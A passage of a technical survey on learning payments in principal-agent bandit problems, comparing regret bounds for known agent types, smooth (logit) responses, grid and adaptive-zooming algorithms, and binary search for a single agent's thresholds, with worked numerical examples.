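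The algorithm uses the agent's choice of arm only through the payoff. In the example, an algorithm that used the choice directly could do better, because an agent who is offered 0.3 reveals its type by the arm it picks. In the worst case, however, such algorithms can gain only logarithmic factors, because the lower bound below also applies to them.

### How much the vectors help

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that with k offers and K types, the regret is at most 2√(3KT ln k). Theorem 3.1 follows by substituting k = 2KN, which gives roughly √(KT log N), and k = 2^K, which gives roughly K√T.

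The improvement is large when there are many arms. With 20 types and 10,000 arms, there are 200,000 thresholds, and the naive bound is about 447√T, leaving out constants. After a million rounds, this allows a loss of 0.45 per round, which is almost no guarantee. The linear bound is about 16√T, or 0.016 per round. Including the factor of 2√3 raises it to 0.056, which is still useful.

With two types and three offers, the vectors make little difference. The bound is then 5.1√T, or 162 after 1,000 rounds and about 1,600 after 100,000. The guarantee becomes better only after about 10,500 rounds than always offering 0.3 to a population in which 30% of agents are type A.

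If the principal saw the agent's type after each round, it could run exponential weights directly, so hiding the type raises the regret bound by a factor of roughly √K. This factor is small when there are few types, and it does not change how regret grows with T.

The algorithm also needs little computation. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, a straightforward implementation takes on the order of kK + K³ operations per round. With 20 types and 10,000 arms, an ordinary computer can do this in a fraction of a second.

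### Why no algorithm can do much better

Theorem 2.3 of Liu and colleagues states that with at least three types and three arms and a large enough T, every algorithm has regret of at least order min(√(KT log N / log K), K√(T / log K)) on some problem, even if it knows the best-response function. This matches Theorem 3.1 up to logarithmic factors. The proof fixes the preferences in advance and hides only the proportions of the types from the algorithm. Its agents are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so a stable mix of agents would not make the problem substantially easier.

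When there are no more arms than types, the hard problem resembles setting a price. Half of the agents take arm 1 if there are no payments, which gives the principal about 2/3. One sixth always take arm 3, which is worthless. The remaining third also start on arm 3, and the K − 2 types among them switch to arm 2, worth 1, at different thresholds. The agents from arm 1 switch to arm 2 for any of these payments too. For five types, the numbers work out like this:

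| Payment on arm 2 | Share of agents who take arm 2 | Payoff from each | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.455 | 11/18 | 0.545 | 1/3 |
| 0.538 | 13/18 | 0.462 | 1/3 |
| 0.600 | 15/18 | 0.400 | 1/3 |

A higher payment attracts more agents but leaves less profit on each, and with these thresholds the two effects cancel exactly. Offering nothing is best because it earns very slightly more than 1/3.

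Suppose a few agents of one type are now replaced with agents of the type that has the next lower threshold. Every payment attracts either both of these types or neither, except a payment equal to the lower threshold, so that offer becomes slightly better than all the others. The principal knows every threshold but not which types were exchanged, and it can find out only by making each of the K − 2 offers many times. If the improvement is Δ, it needs about 1/Δ² tries per offer, or K/Δ² in all. When Δ is about √(K/T), there are too few rounds for this, and missing the best offer reduces the principal's total payoff by about ΔT = √(KT).

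When there are more arms than types, Liu and colleagues divide most of the types into blocks and create an arm for every way of choosing one type from each block. Six types in two blocks of three would give nine such arms, though the proof assumes at least 1,000 types. Paying 1/T on one of these arms attracts the types chosen for it, while the other types in the blocks stay on a worthless arm. In each block, one type is slightly more common than the rest, and the best offer attracts exactly those types.

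The principal then has a small bandit problem in every block, but its only feedback each round is whether the agent accepts the payment. There are about log N / log K blocks, so the number of arms, N, affects the lower bound only through its logarithm, as in the upper bound.

### Paying on several arms

When the principal can pay on several arms at once, the thresholds are no longer the only useful offers, because a payment on one arm changes the threshold for another. Suppose the principal's rewards are (1, 0.5, 0), type A has preferences (0.2, 0, 0.9) and type B has preferences (0.2, 0.8, 0). The thresholds for arm 1 are 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. The principal wants to move A to arm 1 and leave B on arm 2, but any payment on arm 1 alone that moves A also moves B. If 40% of agents are type A, the principal earns 0.3 per round whether it pays 0.7 on arm 1 or pays nothing, and no other single-arm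 offer earns more.

Adding 0.1 on arm 2 solves the problem. Under the offer (0.7, 0.1, 0), A is indifferent between arms 1 and 3, and B is indifferent between arms 1 and 2. If both types break their ties in the principal's favor, the principal earns 0.3 from each A and 0.4 from each B, an average of 0.36. Otherwise, it can offer (0.701, 0.102, 0) and earn almost as much.

To find such offers in general, Liu and colleagues divide all offers into regions within which each type always picks the same arm. The region where A takes arm 1 and B takes arm 2 consists of the offers that satisfy a few linear inequalities. The two that matter here require the payment on arm 1 to be at least 0.7 more than the payment on arm 3 and at most 0.6 more than the payment on arm 2. Every region is defined by linear inequalities like these, so each is a convex solid with flat faces.

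Inside a region, every type's choice is fixed, so moving from one offer to another changes only what the principal pays. The principal's total payoff over any sequence of agents is therefore linear in the payments, and because the region has flat faces, the payoff reaches its maximum at a corner. In the example, the principal gains by lowering both payments until both inequalities hold with equality, at (0.7, 0.1, 0). The best corner generally depends on the mix of agents, so the principal has to keep the corners of every region.

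A corner may not belong to its own region, because agents there are indifferent and might choose another arm. For each corner, Liu and colleagues therefore pick an offer inside the region within distance ε of that corner. They show that the best offer on this list earns at most 2ε less per round than the best possible offer. With ε = 1/T, this loss totals at most 2 over T rounds.

There can be a huge number of corners, but the regret bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of offers, and many offers have nearly identical payoffs. Each offer's vector lies in a K-dimensional cube with sides from −1 to 1. If the principal divides this cube into cells of width 1/T and keeps one offer per occupied cell, it loses at most 1/T per round. There are at most (2T)^K cells, so the logarithm of the number of offers kept is at most K log(2T). Liu and colleagues use a similar count, (6KT)^K, to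 prove their Theorem 3.2, which bounds regret by O(K√(T log(KT))).

This regret bound is √T up to logarithmic factors and does not depend on the number of arms. When the principal does not know how agents respond, the grid argument of the last section gives regret of about T^(7/8) with three arms.

#### The cost of finding the corners

Finding the corners may take far too long. With ten arms and five types, up to 65 inequalities define each region, and a corner is a point where ten of them hold with equality. There are about 1.8 × 10^11 ways to choose those ten, and there can be up to 100,000 regions. A better search would skip most of these combinations, but the principal would still need a weight for every offer it kept. Liu and colleagues do not give a running time for this algorithm, so Theorem 3.2 is a result about how many agents the principal has to meet, not a practical method for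 problems with many arms.

Bernasconi and colleagues explain that finding the sender's best scheme in the persuasion problem is NP-hard even when the distribution of types is known. They also explain that, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, no algorithm with a reasonable running time per round can have sublinear regret in general. Liu and colleagues do not prove anything similar for incentives.

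Bernasconi and colleagues avoid the obstacle by letting the sender publish a menu with one scheme for each type, so that receivers reveal their types by choosing from it. A menu would not help a principal who pays for observable actions. An agent facing several lists of payments would consider only the highest payment for each arm, so the menu would work just like a single offer of those payments.

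#### The missing lower bound

Liu and colleagues do not give a lower bound for general incentives, and their block construction does not provide one. In that construction, a principal who can pay on several arms could promise 1/T on every arm except the worthless one. This would attract every type in the blocks, whichever was most common, so the principal would have nothing to learn.

The construction with prices seems to work for general incentives too. The principal can now also pay on arm 1 to stop agents leaving it, but this raises the payoff of each offer in the table by the same tiny amount, so one slightly better offer can still be hidden among them. If it does work, regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable here as well, and the gap to Theorem 3.2 would be a factor of about √K, ignoring logarithms. It is not clear which bound is closer to the optimal regret.

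### Where the knowledge could come from

The principal's list must include every type that might arrive, but it can also include types that never do. A principal unsure whether A's threshold for arm 1 is 0.30 or 0.31 can therefore list both versions of A as separate types, and the regret bound holds whichever is real. Listing ten times as many types multiplies the bound by a little over three and by a logarithmic factor. The method does not work if the list has to be infinite, as it would for the principal who knew only that D lay between 0.7 and 0.71.

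The list has to come from data. Economists have long estimated how salespeople and online workers respond to pay, and Liu and colleagues cite several such studies. Engineers have developed methods that estimate preferences while the incentives are in use. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) describes a principal who estimates from agents' responses how their costs change with their actions, then uses the estimates to set incentives. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that under a suitable policy the estimates converge to the agents' true types and the average loss approaches zero. These methods suit a principal who deals with the same agents repeatedly. A principal facing anonymous agents could first run a trial with people it can identify, but the trial would have to include every type that turns up later.

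People in a trial may also have reasons to mislead the principal. A type A agent who would accept 0.3 might refuse it if it expected the principal to offer 0.6 later. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies an agent who looks ahead like this, and warns that manipulated reports could mislead the principal. In Liu and colleagues' model, agents consider only the current round, so this problem doesn't affect the guarantee once the list is correct, but it may affect how the list is made.

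### What a wrong threshold costs

Suppose the principal believes that A's threshold is 0.29 when it is really 0.30. Its list then contains an offer of 0.29 on arm 1, which it expects to earn 0.71 from each A. Every A instead stays on arm 3, and the principal earns 0 from them rather than the 0.7 it would have earned by offering 0.30. If 60% of agents are As, an offer of 0.30 earns 0.5 per round on average and an offer of 0.29 earns 0.08. Even if the principal switches to 0.6, it earns only 0.4. It then loses 0.1 in every round, so its regret is linear, because the best offer is not on its list.

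Overestimating the threshold does little harm here. A principal who thinks it is 0.31 earns 0.494 per round, 0.006 less than the best offer would earn, so it makes sense to pay slightly more than the estimated threshold. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, adding 0.01 to each payment ensures that the intended types accept, and the principal overpays them by at most 0.02.

This precaution fails when another type's threshold is only slightly higher and the principal does not want that type to switch, as in the problem with D. A principal who can pay on several arms can still protect itself by raising every payment in proportion to its margin, as described in the last section. But the possible loss under this method grows with the square root of the error, so with an error of 0.01 the principal could lose 0.1 or more per round.

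The principal may at least notice that its list is wrong. According to the list, an agent offered 0.29 on arm 1 takes either arm 1 or arm 2, so the first agent to take arm 3 reveals the error. If A's favourite had been arm 2, A's refusal would have looked the same as a type B agent's choice, and the principal would have had no warning.

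## Guarantees when responses are unknown but change gradually

A principal who cannot list the types that might arrive can still learn which offers work well if agents respond gradually to changes in the offer. An offer close to the best one then earns nearly as much, so the principal loses little by trying only amounts on a grid.

Liu and colleagues state this condition as their Assumption 1.1. Each type picks each arm with some probability that depends on the offer. For any type and any two offers π and π′,

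Σ | Pr[arm i under π] − Pr[arm i under π′] | ≤ L × (largest difference between π and π′ on any one arm),

where the sum runs over the N arms and L is a constant of at least 1. The principal knows L but not the probabilities. With L = 5, raising one payment by 0.01 can change the probabilities by at most 0.05 in total. Every agent who switches counts twice in that total, once for the arm it leaves and once for the arm it joins, so at most 2.5% of agents switch.

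### Where gradual responses come from

An agent can be greedy in every round and still respond gradually on average, if its preferences vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose it adds a random amount to its value for each arm and then picks the best total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale σ, the probability of picking arm i is

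exp((μ_i + π_i)/σ) / Σ exp((μ_k + π_k)/σ),

with the sum over all arms k. Economists call this the logit model and use it widely to describe consumer choice. A short calculation shows that it satisfies Assumption 1.1 with L = 1/σ when σ is at most 1, so less noise means a larger L.

The table gives the model's probability that an agent of type A from the first example takes arm 1. This type has preferences (0.2, 0, 0.5) and a threshold of 0.3 for arm 1.

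| Payment on arm 1 | Greedy | σ = 0.02 (L = 50) | σ = 0.2 (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.29 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Liu and colleagues use σ = 1, which is a lot of noise for preferences between 0 and 1. An agent who likes ten arms equally would then have only a 23% chance of taking the one that pays 1.

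They also prove that Gaussian noise gives a smooth response. The probability of picking an arm is then an integral over the normal curve, and its slope is bounded, so some finite L exists. They do not compute L, which is about 1.1 for two arms and noise with standard deviation 1.

### A grid of offers

For single-arm incentives, the principal first lists the payments 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1 on each arm, which gives about N/ε offers. It then runs an adversarial bandit algorithm that treats each offer as a separate option and ignores anything it could infer about one offer from another.

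For the second part, Liu and colleagues use Tsallis-INF, an algorithm from Zimmert and Seldin (2018). It estimates the total loss of every option in the same way that Exp3 estimates total payoffs. In round t, it picks an option whose estimated total loss is S with probability t/(S − x)², where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As S grows, this probability falls more slowly than under exponential weights, where it falls exponentially. For example, if there are two options in round 100 and one has an estimated total loss 20 higher than the other, the worse option gets a probability of about 11%, compared with 2% under exponential weights with the same learning rate of 0.2. If the gap is 40, the probabilities are 4% and 0.03%. The principal therefore keeps testing options that have done badly, without a separate exploration step.

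Zimmert and Seldin prove that with k options and losses between 0 and 1, regret is at most 4√(kT) + 1 against any adversary. This removes the logarithm from the usual bound of √(kT log k). With k = N/ε, the bound on regret from trying many offers is of order √(NT/ε).

A coarse grid has a cost too. Let the best fixed offer pay p on some arm, and take a grid offer that pays within ε of p on the same arm. The principal may lose in three ways by using the grid offer:

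- Agents choose differently, which changes the rewards it collects by at most Lε.
- Agents take the paid arm more or less often, which changes what it pays by at most Lε.
- The payment itself may be up to ε higher.

The total is at most (2L + 1)ε per round, or (2L + 1)εT over all rounds. A finer grid lowers this cost and raises the other. The two are equal when

ε = N^(1/3) (2L + 1)^(−2/3) T^(−1/3),

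and each is then (2L + 1)^(1/3) N^(1/3) T^(2/3). Leaving out constants, regret is of order (LN)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For T = 1,000,000, N = 10 and L = 5, the costs at different spacings are as follows.

| Spacing ε | Offers | Trying many offers, √(NT/ε) | Coarse grid, 11εT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 14,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.0044 | 2,300 | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |

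The balanced grid has about 230 levels per arm. The main formula, which replaces 2L + 1 with L, gives regret of about 37,000. If the agents were greedy and the principal knew the responses of K = 5 types, the corresponding formula, √(KT log N), would give about 3,400.

Including the constants makes the comparison worse. The principal's payoffs run from −1 to 1, which doubles the regret bound for Tsallis-INF. The full bound at this spacing is then about 430,000 after a million rounds, or 0.43 per round, which guarantees almost nothing. A billion rounds would bring it down to 0.043 per round. With five known types, the bound from the last section is about 14,500 after a million rounds, constants included.

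The smooth bound does not depend on the number of types, because the principal never uses them. It holds even if every agent has a new type, as long as each agent's response changes gradually with the incentive. The bound depends more strongly on the number of arms N than the earlier bound did, growing as N^(1/3) instead of logarithmically.

Tsallis-INF does not require T in advance, but the grid spacing depends on T. A principal who does not know how many agents will come can start with a guess, double it whenever it runs out, and restart on a finer grid each time.

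### Why no algorithm can do much better

Liu and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that for L of at least 3, every algorithm has regret of at least order (LN)^(1/3) T^(2/3) on some problem. In their proof, all arms are worth 1 to the principal except the last, which is worth nothing. For payments x up to one half, agents take the paid arm with a probability proportional to 1/(1 − x). A higher payment attracts more agents, but the principal keeps only 1 − x from each. These effects cancel, so every offer up to one half earns the same.

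Liu and colleagues then hide a slightly better offer by having agents take the payment a little more often on one arm, inside one interval of width ε. The extra probability rises from zero to a peak at the interval's midpoint and falls back to zero. Assumption 1.1 limits how steeply it can rise, so the peak is only about Lε/8.

The principal has to find this interval among roughly N/(2ε) candidates, and offers outside it don't reveal where it is. If Δ is the gain from the best offer, checking one interval takes about 1/Δ² tries, so checking all of them takes about N/(εΔ²). A principal that never finds the interval loses ΔT. Since Δ is proportional to Lε, the search takes about T rounds when ε is near N^(1/3) L^(−2/3) T^(−1/3), about the same as the best grid spacing, and the loss is then of order (LN)^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the numerical example, there are over 500 intervals to search, each about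 0.0085 wide, and the hidden offer gains the principal at most 0.0043 per round.

One step of the proof needs repair when there are many arms. Liu and colleagues treat the principal's feedback as its average payoff plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the principal also sees which arm the agent takes. Agents in this problem take any one arm only about one time in 16N or 8N, so a small rise in that frequency is easier to detect than the proof assumes. The problem can be modified to avoid this by having agents ignore unpaid arms and take an arm that pays x, for x between a quarter and a half, with probability 1/(8(1 − x)). All these payments earn the principal 1/8, and the feedback is about as noisy as the proof requires, so the theorem's rate still holds.

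All agents in the hard problem have the same type, so learning is difficult because the principal doesn't know the response, not because of the order in which agents arrive. But the response is odd because, near the hidden offer, a slightly higher payment makes agents less likely to take the arm. Agents with logit or Gaussian noise never behave like this, and the theorem leaves open whether they are easier to learn about. In some problems with ordinary responses, regret grows just as fast with T. Podimata and Slivkins (2020) point out in *Adaptive Discretization for Adversarial Lipschitz Bandits* that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for a seller who posts prices to random buyers, and those buyers never buy more at a higher price.

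### From gradual to greedy

Dividing the regret rate by T gives an average loss per round of order (LN/T)^(1/3), which shrinks towards zero as T grows for any fixed L. With L = 5 and N = 10, it reaches 0.1 after about 50,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

When LN is of order T, the bound is linear in T and no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks. With ten arms and a million rounds, this happens when L is about 100,000, which in the logit model means noise with a scale of 0.00001. The lower bound is also linear at that point, so no algorithm can guarantee a shrinking average loss. Greedy agents correspond to infinite L, where the guarantee disappears, consistent with the impossibility result.

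Smooth agents can defeat the principal even when the hidden interval is as wide as N/T, because every miss gives the same feedback and binary search therefore does not help. In the problem with D, the interval had to be narrower than about 2^(−T).

### Grids that adapt

A uniform grid gives as many offers to unpromising payments as to promising ones. Podimata and Slivkins's adversarial zooming method refines the grid only where offers are doing well. The principal starts with a single region containing all payments. In each round, it uses a variant of Exp3 to choose a region and makes an offer from it. At first, its estimate of a region's payoff is very uncertain. Once the uncertainty is smaller than the possible variation in payoffs within the region, more offers from the whole region teach the principal little, so it splits the region in half. The region's current probability of being chosen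 must also be high enough, since an adversary could otherwise trick the principal into splitting regions that no longer perform well.

How much this helps depends on how widely the good offers are spread. Suppose the principal collects all offers within about δ of the best and covers them with intervals of width δ. If the number of intervals grows as δ^(−z), then z is the zooming dimension. Liu and colleagues apply the method in their Corollary 4.2 and get regret of order

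T^((z+1)/(z+2)) × ((2L + 1)N)^(z/(z+2)) × log⁵ T.

For single-arm incentives, z is at most 1, which gives T^(2/3) again. If the payoff has a rounded peak, the offers whose payoff is within δ of the best span a width of about √δ, so covering them takes about δ^(−1/2) intervals of width δ. Then z = 1/2 and regret grows as T^(3/5).

With adversarial arrivals, a rounded peak for each type is not quite enough. Podimata and Slivkins count an offer as good if it was nearly the best over at least one sufficiently long opening stretch of rounds, so many offers can count as good if the peak moves as the mix of agents changes. Their examples with z = 1/2 combine a few random environments whose good offers lie in separate regions. In each environment, the offers in the other regions all earn the same baseline.

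The factor log⁵ T is also large, about 500,000 after a million rounds. Ignoring the other factors, T^(3/5) log⁵ T is smaller than T^(2/3) only after roughly 10^200 rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the bound is not a reason for a principal to prefer it to a uniform grid. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), which studies a related model where a principal pays agents to explore, likewise finds no worst-case gain from adaptive grids and leaves open how much they help on particular problems.

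### Paying on several arms

With general incentives, the grid has to cover every combination of payments, which takes about ε^(−N) offers. Liu and colleagues balance the same two losses and get regret of order L^(N/(N+2)) T^((N+1)/(N+2)). For ten arms, the exponent on T is 11/12. In the numerical example, the best spacing is about 0.21, which gives about five levels per arm and more than five million offers. The principal has a million rounds, so it could not try each offer even once. Bringing the average loss down to 0.1 would take about 10^19 rounds, compared with 50,000 for single-arm incentives.

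The comparison is not entirely fair, because a principal who can pay on several arms is measured against a better benchmark. Liu and colleagues also give no lower bound here. Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions*, note that T^((N+1)/(N+2)) is the best possible rate for smooth payoffs in N dimensions, but payoffs from incentives have more structure. For example, an agent with random preferences is a greedy agent whose preferences change each round, so the earlier argument about raising every payment in proportion to its margin applies. With three arms, that argument gives T^(7/8) for any L, while the smooth bound gives T^(4/5). Smoothness therefore improves an already sublinear rate for general incentives, whereas with single-arm incentives the principal cannot learn without it.

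### When the principal does not know L

The best grid spacing depends on L, and so does the rule for splitting regions in adversarial zooming. Earlier algorithms for smooth bandit problems also required knowing L, as *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) observes. A principal who sets the grid as if L were 1 still gets the T^(2/3) rate, but the regret grows in proportion to L instead of L^(1/3). Liu and colleagues remark that this is true of any fixed grid chosen without knowing L.

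Krishnamurthy and colleagues reduce this loss with an algorithm that runs several bandit algorithms side by side, each suited to a different degree of smoothness, while a master algorithm learns which one to follow. For payments on one arm, its regret is of order T^(2/3) √L. If L is 1,000, the factor multiplying T^(2/3) is about 32, compared with 10 for a principal who knows L and 1,000 for one who guesses that L is 1.

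They also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of T^(2/3) L^(1/3) for every L without knowing L. An algorithm that does well when L is small cannot spend many rounds searching narrow intervals, but when L is large, the best offer may be in one. The principal can keep the factor L^(1/3) only by accepting regret that grows faster with T, such as T^(3/4). *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (2019) reports a similar unavoidable penalty, a power of T rather than a logarithm, when the smoothness of the payoffs is unknown.

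### Whether agents respond gradually

Smoothness is most plausible for small, frequent decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of daily necessities, where a slightly larger discount should make a customer slightly more likely to buy. Greedy agents can also respond smoothly in aggregate. The loss from using a coarse grid depends only on the total payoff over all rounds, so the same guarantee holds for greedy agents if their thresholds are spread out enough that changing any payment by ε changes the choices of at most a fraction Lε of them.

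But many people may share the same firm limit. Liu and colleagues describe shoppers who wait for a record discount and online workers who accept a task only above a minimum pay. If 10% of agents switch at exactly the same payment, no finite L describes their responses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue more generally that sudden jumps are common in practice. For instance, a small change in a computer system's settings can have a large effect when the system is nearly overloaded.

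They propose keeping the jumps and changing the benchmark. Regret is measured against the best blurred offer, whose payment varies at random by up to h in either direction. For payments on one arm, regret over T rounds is of order √(T/h), with no assumption about how agents respond. With h = 0.01 and a million rounds, √(T/h) is 10,000.

Blurring lowers the benchmark only slightly when a small overpayment does little harm. In the first example, with 30% type A agents, the best payment is 0.6, which earns the principal 0.40. A payment of 0.61 blurred by 0.01 still attracts everyone and earns 0.39 on average. In the problem where only an offer of exactly D does well, blurring lowers that offer's payoff from about 0.42 to at most 0.30, the principal's payoff from offering nothing.

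## Learning the thresholds of a single unknown agent

The problem with D was hard because a slight overpayment also attracted agents the principal preferred to leave alone. If the same agent returns every round, an overpayment attracts nobody else, and what the principal learns about the agent stays true in later rounds. Scheid and colleagues show that these two facts let a principal learn almost as fast as if it had known the agent's preferences from the start.

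In this model, the agent is greedy and knows its own preferences, which lie between 0 and 1 and never change. The principal offers a payment on one arm at a time. It knows neither the agent's preferences nor its own mean rewards. When the agent takes arm i, the principal receives a random reward whose mean, v_i, it has to estimate.

### Searching for each threshold

The principal starts with binary search on each arm. Suppose the agent is type A from the first example, with preferences (0.2, 0, 0.5) and a threshold of 0.3 for arm 1. The search for that threshold begins like this:

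| Round | Offer on arm 1 | Agent picks | Possible range for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | arm 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | arm 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | arm 1 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | arm 1 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | arm 3 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Each round halves the range, so ⌈log₂ T⌉ rounds narrow it to a width of at most 1/T. If T is 1,000,000, the search takes 20 rounds per arm, or 200 rounds for ten arms.

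The principal then adds 1/T to the upper end of each range to get its offer for that arm. This offer is always above the threshold, so the agent takes the arm however it breaks ties. The offer exceeds the threshold by at most 2/T, so the principal overpays by at most 2 over the whole game.

From then on, the principal can get the agent to take any arm at a known price. It faces an ordinary bandit problem with N options, where the payoff of arm i is its reward minus the padded offer, so it can use any standard bandit algorithm. Since a higher μ_i lowers the threshold by the same amount, the most profitable arm has the largest v_i + μ_i. If the principal's rewards are (1, 0.2, 0), these sums are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.5 for type A. The principal should pay for arm 1, which earns it 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 per round.

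When average rewards lie between 0 and 1, a search round costs at most 2, so the guarantee is

R_T ≤ 2 + 2N⌈log₂ T⌉ + the regret of the bandit algorithm.

Scheid and colleagues use UCB, an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible payoff given the data so far. With N arms and T rounds, the main term of the regret bound is 8√(NT log T). For ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 94,000, or 0.09 per round, while the search for the thresholds adds about 400 in total. If the best arm is clearly better than the others, regret grows only as log T. No algorithm can do much better, because a principal who knew every threshold would still have to learn its own rewards.

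A principal who knows its rewards, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, would not need the bandit algorithm. It could search for 200 rounds, work out the best arm and pay for that arm in every later round, with a total regret of about 400. The bound for five known types arriving in any order was about 14,500 over the same million rounds, so knowing that there is only one type can help the principal more than knowing how each of five types responds.

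Dogan and colleagues had earlier approached the same problem with random offers instead of binary search. After each choice, the principal learns that the chosen arm's preference plus payment was at least as high as any other arm's. It keeps an estimate of the preferences that fits all these inequalities. In round t, it offers random payments on every arm with probability m/t, where m is a constant, to collect new inequalities. Otherwise it pays for the arm that looks most profitable, plus a margin that shrinks as the number of random offers grows.

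Dogan and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(T log T), with constants that grow exponentially in the number of arms. This rate is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, because the expected number of random offers grows only as log T. The margin therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√(log T), far too slowly for regret near √T. With the settings that Scheid and colleagues chose when they ran the algorithm, the margin is still about 0.09 after a million rounds, whereas binary search overpays by at most 0.000002.

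#### When the available arms change

Searching arm by arm is impractical if there are many arms or if the available arms change every round. Scheid and colleagues therefore also study a version in which d numbers describe each arm, and both the agent's preference and the principal's average reward are linear in those numbers. The principal then needs to learn one vector of d weights instead of a threshold for every arm.

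To learn the agent's preferences, the principal offers an incentive of 3 on one arm and 3 + x on another. No preference gap in this version exceeds 2, so the agent must pick one of these two arms. Its choice shows whether it prefers the first arm by more or less than x, which rules out some of the possible weight vectors. Halving the set of possible vectors may not narrow it in the directions that matter for the arms on offer, so the principal repeats this test whenever too much uncertainty remains about the current arms. This happens in at most 192 d log(dT) rounds, about 15,000 when d is 5 and T is a million. The total regret is of order d√T log T.

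### Several hidden types

Binary search goes wrong if the answers come from different types. Suppose type A agents have a threshold of 0.3 for arm 1 and type B agents have a threshold of 0.6. The first agent is a B, who turns down 0.5, so the principal rules out every lower amount. If the next 19 agents are As, they accept every later offer, and the search settles on 0.5, which is neither type's threshold.

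An offer of 0.5 attracts only the As and overpays them by 0.2. If 60% of later agents are As, the principal earns 0.38 per round with this offer, compared with 0.5 with an offer of 0.3. If 30% are As, the principal earns 0.29, compared with 0.4 with an offer of 0.6. In both cases, the principal's regret from continuing to offer 0.5 grows linearly with the number of rounds.

A more careful principal could sometimes tell which type refused from the arm the agent chose, but couldn't tell from an acceptance which type accepted. If the mix of types were stable, the principal could learn more by repeating each offer and watching the share of agents who accept it, but in an arbitrary sequence that share may change at any time.

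Padding can also attract a type that the principal would do better not to attract, as in the problem with D. Every arm has one price when there is only one type, but with several types a payment produces a mixture of responses, some of which the principal may not want.

These difficulties disappear if the principal recognises each agent before making an offer, because it can then run a separate search for each one.

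### When agents choose amounts

Research on adaptive incentive design often takes this approach, for example to model an electricity company and its customers. Each agent chooses an amount from a continuous range instead of one of N arms.

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, agent i chooses an amount x to minimise ℓ_i(x) + p_i x, where ℓ_i is its private cost and p_i is the planner's charge per unit. For example, a household with private cost (x − 3)² uses 3 units of electricity when there is no charge and 3 − p/2 units at a charge of p. If the planner knows that the cost is quadratic and sees the household use 2.5 units at a charge of 1 and 2 units at a charge of 2, it can work out that a charge of 4 will reduce use to 1 unit.

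Each response here gives the planner an equation, whereas a greedy agent choosing between arms gives only a yes or no. A small error in the charge also causes only a small error in the amount. A response at the edge of the range gives only an inequality. For example, a household that uses nothing at a charge of 10 shows only that 10 is high enough to stop its use, so the planner leaves such responses out of its estimates.

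The planner assumes the costs are polynomials of a known degree and estimates the coefficients by least squares, because its records of the charges contain random errors. It sets random charges whenever it has too little information and otherwise sets the charge calculated from its estimates. The number of random charges grows roughly as t^γ log t, where γ is a constant the planner chooses. Regret in this paper is the sum of squared distances between the amounts agents choose and the amounts the planner wants. It also grows as t^γ log t, and γ can be as low as 2/3.

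*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* extends the method to agents whose choices affect one another's costs, as when drivers share roads. It also lowers γ to 1/2, but measures regret as the sum of squared losses. Squaring shrinks small losses, so this rate is not comparable to √T regret elsewhere. If the squared losses sum to order √T log T, the unsquared losses can sum to as much as T^(3/4)√(log T), or about 0.12 per round after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

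If the agents' responses are noisy, ordinary least squares gives biased estimates. The planner can correct this by setting the same charge three times. Because the noise is independent across responses, combining them removes the bias without changing the rates.

### Agents who are still learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent always chooses its best response. An agent that is still learning its own preferences will make mistakes, and a single mistake can permanently mislead a binary search. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives an example of such an agent, a company that sells a utility the use of pooled home batteries and whose profit depends on weather, demand and market prices.

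They assume that, after an initial period, the agent chooses wrongly in round t with probability at most k√(log(2t)/t), for some constant k. With k = 1, this allows about 7,000 wrong choices in a million rounds. They prove that an agent can meet this condition by usually picking the arm that looks best and occasionally trying another at random.

Mistakes can make the agent's choices inconsistent, so the principal looks for the preferences that best fit them. Suppose that an agent with a threshold of 0.3 accepts 0.35 twice and turns down 0.4 once by mistake. No threshold fits all three answers. A threshold of 0.35 fits both acceptances and is off by 0.05 on the refusal, while a threshold of 0.4 fits the refusal and is off by 0.05 on each acceptance. The principal therefore estimates the threshold as 0.35, which has the smaller total error. Occasional mistakes matter less as the number of answers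 grows.

Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, put the regret of this method at T^(11/12), up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of arms. Ignoring those factors, the average loss over a million rounds is 0.32 per round. Liu and Ratliff improve the rate to about √(NT) for the same kind of agent.

#### Agents who go by past averages

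Liu and Ratliff also study an agent that does not know its true preferences. The agent keeps an average of its past rewards from each arm and picks the arm with the highest average plus incentive. The principal cannot see these averages. Liu and Ratliff measure the principal's regret against the best payment in each round given the agent's current averages, since no fixed offer would suit an agent whose averages keep changing.

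The thresholds now move during the search. Suppose the agent has taken arm 3 four times, with an average reward of 0.5. If the fifth reward is 1, the average rises to 0.6, and the threshold for arm 1 rises with it from 0.3 to 0.4. A binary search that had already narrowed the range to between 0.28 and 0.31 would never find the new threshold. After 100 rewards averaging 0.5, another reward of 1 would raise the average by only about 0.005.

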